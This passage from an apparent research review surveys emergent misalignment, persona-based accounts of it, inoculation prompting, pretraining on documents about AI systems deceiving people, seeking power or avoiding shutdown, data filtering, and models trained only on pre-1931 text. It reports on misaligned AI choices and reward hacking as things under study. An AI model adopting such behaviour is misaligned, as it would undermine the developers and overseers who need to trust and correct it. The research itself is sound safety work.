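The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion weights but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. But in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), four models with 7 to 27 billion weights gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Both studies used medical data, so the subject of the data alone does not explain the disagreement.

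Scoring is part of the difficulty. In the usual method, an AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that a small Qwen model appeared misaligned by this method after training on ordinary, harmless datasets. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that the method overestimates emergent misalignment because it counts several kinds of response that do not show a broad change in the model.

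### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a general account that covers both the bird names and the insecure code. In their account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with it. They consider it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but more questionable to attribute them to the network.

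On this account, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. The training examples serve as evidence about a latent source, the Assistant's character. Someone who slips flaws into code is more likely than average to be malicious, so other malicious behaviour becomes more likely too. Similarly, someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

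*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this kind of spread by fine-tuning models on a character's answers in one domain and testing them in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophantic characters were still excessively agreeable in the new domains, and characters that made things up still did so. An evil character's traits also carried over, but more weakly.

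Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the account describes AI assistants. At one extreme, the network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to pursue them. At the other, it might resemble an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own. Evans told Qureshi that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour probably works through personas at present, but that cheating to gain reward in training may be an exception.

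### Changing the training prompts

If a model learns from what an example implies about the speaker, changing the prompt should change what it learns from the same reply. Inoculation prompting uses this effect. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as insecure code, in the training prompts and leave the request out when they use the model. In Marks and colleagues' terms, the insecure code is then evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, not that it is malicious.

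*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains the effect through the training loss. With the instruction in the prompt, the model already assigns the bad reply a higher probability, so the reply adds less to the loss, and changing the model's general behaviour would reduce the loss by less. This explanation is compatible with the one about personas, because a relevant instruction makes the reply both more probable and less informative about the speaker.

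The instruction has to be relevant to the behaviour. In Nadaf's experiment, adding an explanation for the bad behaviour reduced how far the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers. A scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour. However, a well-behaved model may refuse such instructions, and several of those tested in *Inoculation Adapters* often failed to produce harmful advice. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

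Inoculation does not always remove the behaviour. Evans told Qureshi that models often seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training context. The developer also has to know what to inoculate against, so someone who wanted a model to use old bird names would have to foresee that it might also change its answer about the number of states.

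Narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning, as Afonin and colleagues found in work that Vetter and colleagues cite. Bigelow and colleagues had already shown with learning curves that a prompt full of a persona's answers can move a model towards that persona, although their examples came from the same broad set of questions as the test.

### Removing the persona during fine-tuning

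If persona accounts are right, the network already has some internal structure for bad characters before it sees any bad training data. To look for this structure, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B generate a response and then process it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the response were the same both times, so the difference in activations came from how the prompt described the speaker.

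Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, keeping the four main directions of difference out of 5,120 dimensions in each. The directions from different domains overlapped more than 600 times as much as random directions would. Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the network's activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added them to the original model, which had never trained on such advice.

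| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added at increasing strength | From 0.0% to 45.4% |

These results are strong evidence that existing persona directions can produce broad misalignment and that fine-tuning normally uses them. However, the model trained without these directions also failed to learn to give the harmful advice, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. The results therefore do not show that the directions are responsible only for misalignment spreading beyond that task. Giving reckless advice may be part of the persona, or the intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad character. The random directions were also an imperfect control, because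 they may have carried less of the network's activity than the persona directions did.

When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, as the model generated its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. These results come from one model that had already been through post-training, so they can't show whether the structure came from pretraining.

### Villains in web text

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of pretraining text that might have produced such personas. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that ideally each represent one concept. For each of four open models, they compared versions trained on harmful advice with versions trained on harmless advice and selected about 30 features that seemed relevant to the difference.

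They then amplified each feature in an aligned model, and about a fifth produced misaligned behaviour. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activated on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Amplifying it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Amplifying random features had almost no effect.

Next, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the effective features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites and accounts of domination and control. Other features responded to sarcasm and mockery on almost any subject. The developers had not published the models' training data, so these documents came from a similar public collection. A document can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

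The researchers fine-tuned models on such text to test whether it could cause misalignment. They first paired the human-written documents with suitable prompts and cleaned up their formatting. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote based on the documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with much less incoherence. Pairs based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

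Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. This would explain why training on a story about a villain has little effect, while training on a villainous answer to a user has more. They could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written wording. The bird-name results suggest that machine-written wording may not be necessary, since those answers came from a printed book and still changed the persona, though in a different way.

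### Damage to other personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning changes which character the Assistant resembles and also damages the model's ability to represent different personas and keep them consistent. They argue that the model can no longer play other characters as well as before, which it should still be able to do if only the Assistant's character had changed.

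They had models from four families answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 personas, and repeated every question ten times. After training on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale more often. For GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. The models' average score for consistency across repeated answers fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of this instability was a side effect of fine-tuning on code.

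A personality questionnaire provides clearer evidence. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but was 27% after fine-tuning on secure code. Its scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, and it still made no mistakes on a simple task with the same response format. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 personas also varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning on insecure code, most clearly in the final layers.

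Costa and Vicente present this collapse as an addition to the shift in the Assistant's character, and the two could occur together. Collapse alone would not explain why the model's answers become malicious rather than merely crude or erratic.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case against the idea that the model adopts a generally evil persona. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts.

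Harmful content written as advice also produced considerably more misalignment than the same content written as code. Most test questions resemble requests for advice, so this fits the pattern of more misalignment when test questions are closer to the training data.

To compare fine-tuning on insecure code with a change of persona, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, or put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The table shows averages for four models, with harmfulness scored from 0 to 100.

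| Method | Harmfulness | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil instruction | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | 0.43 |

With the evil instruction, the correlation varied widely around its average, from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. Only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation in every model. This rules out a complete switch to one evil character that behaves the same way everywhere, but not a persona that becomes more likely in contexts resembling the training data, as in the experiment with seafood recipes. However, the persona selection model does not predict how quickly the effect should fade with distance from the training data, whereas Li and colleagues can estimate this before training.

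Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that all emergent misalignment uses the same internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three separately misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on harmful advice. The two results are compatible, and the shared direction may reflect training on bad advice more than misalignment in general.

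In their main test of distance, Li and colleagues trained models only on insecure code and harmful advice. If the same pattern holds for old bird names, the model should give more nineteenth-century answers to questions about animals than to questions about government or technology. Betley and colleagues' dataset is small, so testing this would take little compute.

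## What later training leaves of text added to or removed from pretraining

Vetter and colleagues suspected that descriptions of villains in web text had shaped the personas they found, but they did not pretrain a model without such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, to test whether a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to choose such behaviour when its prompt identifies it as an AI. They also measured how much of the effect remained after post-training.

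### Documents about good and bad AI

The models had 6.9 billion weights. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. One run cost about $35,000. There were four main versions:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that a keyword filter linked to AI, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection.
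- Two more models trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned action would always help an AI pursue any of many different aims, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time.

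Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each of them, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind. The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction, and each one put an AI in a similar situation and explained why it chose one action over the other. The models wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

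All the models then had the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when the prompt identified them as AIs.

| Pretraining text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
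|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Bad behaviour added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Good behaviour added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

Before post-training, the documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 percentage points, from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the difference was 29 points with this prompt and 22 to 26 points with three others. The effect of filtering shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

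The documents about bad behaviour had raised the rate by 6 points, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The post-training was a fairly mild test of persistence. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. With the same prompt, the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices fell by only 4 points. Tice and colleagues largely copied the post-training recipe of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, but left out its reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B, which was not trained on any of their documents, chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time.

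### How far the result extends

A model might have learned the answers to the article questions, since the documents described nearly the same situations. The textbook questions control for this, and the fall from 40% to 6% shows that the effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. But the textbook questions have the same format as the article questions and cover similar dangers. A commenter on an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect arose because the documents closely resembled the questions.

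Some of the researchers' other results support this. When they instead added stories with kind and reliable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the models improved far less. The stories contained much less text about what an AI should do, so closeness to the questions may not be the only reason for the difference. On a test of five broad personality traits, the main models hardly differed.

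The artificial origin of the documents cannot explain the results, because the documents about good behaviour and those about bad behaviour came from the same process and had opposite effects before post-training. The filtered model provides evidence about human-written text, but its filter was crude. For example, it removed anything that mentioned large language models, along with many harmless articles on technology and defence.

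The starting point of 45% is also close to chance. The model may have scored this way more because it could barely tell the options apart than because it expected AI systems to behave badly. The test can distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

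OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

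On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. All three had similar average scores in tests where they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model. The experiment did not include documents spread throughout pretraining, so we don't know whether their effects would have lasted better.

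Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now accepts that its method is not a universal solution when models go through the post-training that commercial developers use. The method also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on harmful advice. Models trained with it scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven tests of general ability, though part of that drop could be chance because there was only one run of each version.

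The earlier and revised versions of *Alignment Pretraining* differ on whether harmless fine-tuning brings back earlier tendencies. In the earlier version, which used about a tenth as much artificial text, the unfiltered model and the one trained on bad behaviour largely returned to their original rates after fine-tuning on multiple-choice and programming questions. In the revised version, the models stayed near their post-training rates through a similar but longer test.

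Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that misaligned behaviour by the company's agents came largely from the pretrained model, and that post-training had not discouraged it enough. Anthropic now trains Claude on documents that fit its constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave, as well as on examples of good answers. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, training pretrained models on artificial documents about reward hacking (cheating to gain reward) made them cheat more or less often, depending on the documents. The change often remained after further post-training.

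### Removing a body of knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text from pretraining instead of adding it. They wanted to release open models without a body of biological knowledge that could be misused. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

They also trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and *Alignment Pretraining* later used the unfiltered one as the starting point for its own model. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms on a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

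The filtered models did no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer to their test questions separately. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading were not clearly lower. The researchers warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the gap unchanged, although it quickly undid one of those other safeguards. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and they acknowledge that a determined person could train for longer. They think collecting enough good data would be harder.

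When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it and performed well. They had kept the general ability to read a scientific text, and filtering had removed only knowledge stored in their weights.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed in documents that gave false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents' vocabulary may have helped the models guess the right answers even though the content was wrong.

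Filtering had a large and durable effect here, but in *Alignment Pretraining* it did much less than adding text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests does not need it. A model cannot recall a fact it has never seen, so fine-tuning has to supply it. But a model can choose a deceptive action in a two-choice question without having trained on any document about deceptive AI, and post-training can change that choice without teaching it anything new. This explanation is a hypothesis drawn from a few studies, and no single experiment has filtered both kinds of text and compared the results.

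### Early or late

Tice and colleagues also varied whether they added the artificial documents throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after midtraining. The two late versions used about 500 million tokens of documents, less than a tenth of the amount added throughout training. The table shows the models' misaligned choices on the article questions, again with prompts that described the models as an AI.

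| Documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than early ones, although there were far fewer of them. The final stage is a poor test of timing because the documents made up half of its text and only 1% of the text elsewhere. Midtraining allows a cleaner comparison, since both models trained on bad behaviour saw the same share of documents in that stage, and one had also seen ten times as many earlier. That model ended up with the lower misalignment rate, 51% against 67%. Its rate had dropped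 early in midtraining while it was still seeing such documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

After post-training, the models that did best had been trained on examples of good behaviour throughout pretraining, but models given such examples only in the final billion tokens came within 2 points of them. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

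Networks retain some record of the order in which they saw their training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that its average activations for the datasets lined up from never seen, through seen in the past, to seen recently. Training the model again on an old dataset moved that dataset's activations towards the recent end. The activations therefore contain information about training order, but this does not show that the information affects what the model writes.

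The best time to introduce data can also depend on how people later use the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included refusals and harmful web passages rewritten to explain the dangers. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text until then.

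With ordinary sampling, the models that started on safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest straight after pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. The researchers also tried a search method that discards continuations the model associates with a marker for harmful text. It generally worked best when safety data was included from the beginning, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, but the models with the most were not always the safest, so quantity alone cannot explain the results.

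Early data can have a clearer advantage for general skills. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared training on abstract data before, during and after pretraining on ordinary language. Question answering improved most when the abstract data came first, less when it came in the middle, and not at all on average when it came last, even at the best learning rate tested. Adding three more rounds of abstract data during language training had mixed effects, so timing mattered more than the amount of abstract data.

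Abstract data may help most at the start because the model can build on them while it learns language. The two-choice questions measure a tendency that a few documents can change directly at the end. The gap in biology lasted because neither general text nor a modest amount of fine-tuning replaced what the filter had removed. How long early data matter therefore depends on whether later training builds on them, counteracts them or does neither.

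Model size probably matters as well. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that early data can make later data harder to fit, especially for small models. Small models lack spare capacity, so they have to reuse neurons that have already specialised, and networks become harder to change as training goes on. Including some of the later data near the start of training reduced the problem in models with up to about a billion weights.

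*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic measures. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning, and differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. Large commercial models may therefore be less sensitive to the order of their pretraining text than the small models in most of these experiments.

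## A model trained only on text from before 1931

A cutoff date keeps later subjects out of pretraining text without the list of identifying terms that filtering by subject requires. If all the training documents date from before 1931, none describes digital computers or the Python programming language. Researchers can then test the model on later subjects without contamination, meaning the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

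*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation.

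Levine and colleagues made example conversations for talkie from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, because ordinary post-training would have taught it modern facts and manners. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to further prompts and trained talkie towards the better answers, which introduced some modern influence. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion weights wrote in listicles.

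### How later text gets past the cutoff

Text written after 1930 can enter the training data when a library records the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book has a later introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents whose phrases looked too modern, but some later text remained. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. The 13-billion-weight model had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

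Knowledge from after 1930 doesn't show up in every answer. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". An answer that suits the period is therefore weak evidence that a model has no later knowledge.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a less obvious kind of leak in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens. It had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to library records that date a journal or series by the year it began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter.

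Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked the training text for a set of small Polish models with a 1918 cutoff. The text included 13 scans of modern editions, none of which could be identified from the recorded date. Searching for years and words from after the cutoff also produces false alarms. One document from 1908 mentioned 1968 as the end date of a loan, and a scanning error in an encyclopedia had turned 1289 into 1989. Kocur estimated that, after the clean-up, post-cutoff text from one of the two sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Even 0.04% of talkie's training data would be about 100 million tokens.

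### Surprise at later events

To test whether the cutoff had worked overall, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / length of the description in bytes

Talkie's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model rates a text, rose for descriptions of events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprisal is given here in bits per byte, and an English letter usually takes up one byte. A rise of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable.

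Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether descriptions of recent events are simply harder to predict, whatever a model has read. The historical models' surprisal began to rise around their own cutoff dates, while the surprisal of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed flat or fell slightly for recent decades. Kocur found a similar contrast with single words placed in matching sentences. The largest Polish model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for later vocabulary than for period vocabulary, and modern Polish models showed no such gap.

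Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights trained on 80 billion tokens of text, could provide another control. According to Kocur, the models' cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946, so researchers could compare a model whose training text ends before an event with one whose training text continues past it.

Average surprise can rise even if a few later facts have leaked into the training data, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened. In the table, an answer is a strict success if it gives the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. A lenient success doesn't require the correct year.

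| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained only | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, pretrained only | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine of the 1,025 later events. The true leakage could be larger, because talkie fully recalled only about a third of the events its training data should have covered, and it may store leaked facts just as poorly.

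Post-training greatly improved talkie's recall of earlier events but hardly changed its recall of later ones. This suggests post-training mainly taught the model to answer questions using information from pretraining, although conversations with Claude may also have supplied some older facts. Luo and colleagues set stricter limits on TypewriterLM's example answers, allowing only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

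### The gap between talkie and its twin

Talkie did about as well as its modern counterpart on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. The gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, so part of it was due to the cutoff date of talkie's training text.

The twin has the same design and training compute as talkie, but its text differs in quality and subject as well as date. Every document in talkie's training data began on paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

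The wording of the test questions matters too. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue. They kept only questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite a sample of them in an older style.

| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
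| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B scored 15 points higher than talkie with modern wording. With older wording, its lead was less than 2 points, mostly because Qwen3-4B's score fell. Removing anachronistic subjects, as Levine and colleagues did, does not correct for the effect of wording, so this effect may account for some of the gap that remained between talkie and its twin.

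### Python from examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks from its training data. Talkie's training text predates programming languages, so the model offers a cleaner test. Some code could have leaked into that text, but the leaks researchers have identified concern historical events.

Levine and colleagues tested pairs of historical and modern models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and solved it if at least one program was correct. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts at a problem has a 63% chance of solving it.

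The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly and steadily with more training compute. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. If a is 0 and z is 25, the two functions are

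encode(x) = (x + 5) mod 26

decode(x) = (x − 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter y is 24, so it becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d. Decoding d gives −2 mod 26 = 24, or y again. The prompt contained the code for encoding, and talkie wrote the code for decoding by changing one plus sign to a minus.

An induction head can copy text, but copying alone would have failed here. Talkie had to change the one sign that reverses the shift and reproduce the rest of a line of unfamiliar punctuation exactly. Levine and colleagues think its success suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

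It is still only one problem. The line contains two plus signs, so a model that copied it and changed one at random would be right half the time. Shift ciphers are also much older than 1930, and talkie's training text probably explained how to undo one, so the Python notation may have been the only new part. A set of functions with less familiar inverses would better test whether talkie can work out how to reverse a procedure.

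### Representing the past

If a cutoff date gives a model a more accurate picture of its period, talkie should do well at writing as people did then. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chronologic* with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. The researchers scored some models by whether they gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false or anachronistic alternatives. They also had models write their own answers, which Claude models compared with the authentic ones.

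| Model | Scoring | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained only | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Its modern twin | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, after post-training | Free answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The two kinds of score are not comparable. Talkie scored better on probabilities than every other model tested, including some much larger ones. But fine-tuning a modern 7-billion-weight Qwen model on period text raised its score for filling in missing text from 8.6 to 36.2, close to talkie's. A model can therefore acquire much of this advantage without being trained only on text from before 1931.

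In free answers, recent reasoning models did far better than talkie. GPT-6 Astra even matched the style of the requested date more closely, with an average error of 4 years against talkie's 12.6. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable, so this is not a fair comparison of historical and modern training data, but it does show that a model with broad knowledge can get close to a period's style from a description in the prompt. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

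The modern models still tended towards caricature, such as using too many "thees" and "thous" in nineteenth-century dialogue. Talkie's weakness is that its training data spans many decades, and the cutoff alone doesn't train it to keep the 1840s separate from the 1920s.

### Larger models and later discoveries

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They estimated that they could eventually collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest historical models.

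The most ambitious use of such a model would be to test whether it can make a discovery that came after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a test that removes the theory from the training data, supplies only earlier observations and consistency requirements, and checks whether the model finds similar principles. The paper cites Machina Mirabilis, another historical-model project, as a recent attempt. Levine and colleagues suggest Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the 1935 helicopter patent as further targets, but have not reported results on them.

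Leakage is a greater problem here than in the tests of surprise. A few footnotes added after the cutoff barely affect an average over thousands of events, but a single leaked explanation of general relativity could make a success worthless as evidence. A failure by a model of talkie's size would also be weak evidence of what larger models could do.

### A network that never saw real text in training

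Talkie's training data contained a great deal of English but no Python. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences and no natural language. They gave it real text only as context.

Each token is a byte, one of the 256 values that computers use to store text. A new random program generates every training sequence:

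1. The program has between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number from −1 to 1.
2. At each step, a node takes a new value, which is a random function of several nodes' values plus a little noise. Some nodes change only every second, fourth or later step, so they carry information over long stretches.
3. The program notes whether each of the first eight nodes is in the upper or lower half of its range. These eight binary digits make one byte.

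The transformer's only input is the bytes. Every training sequence has a new source, as in Feder and Urbanke's experiments, so there is no list of tasks to memorise. The ideal predictor has the same form as the generalising predictor, G, but with random programs in place of urns.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A uniform guess has a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, about 200,000 English words, the model's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. These figures are not directly comparable across languages, because a character takes about one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in the other four.

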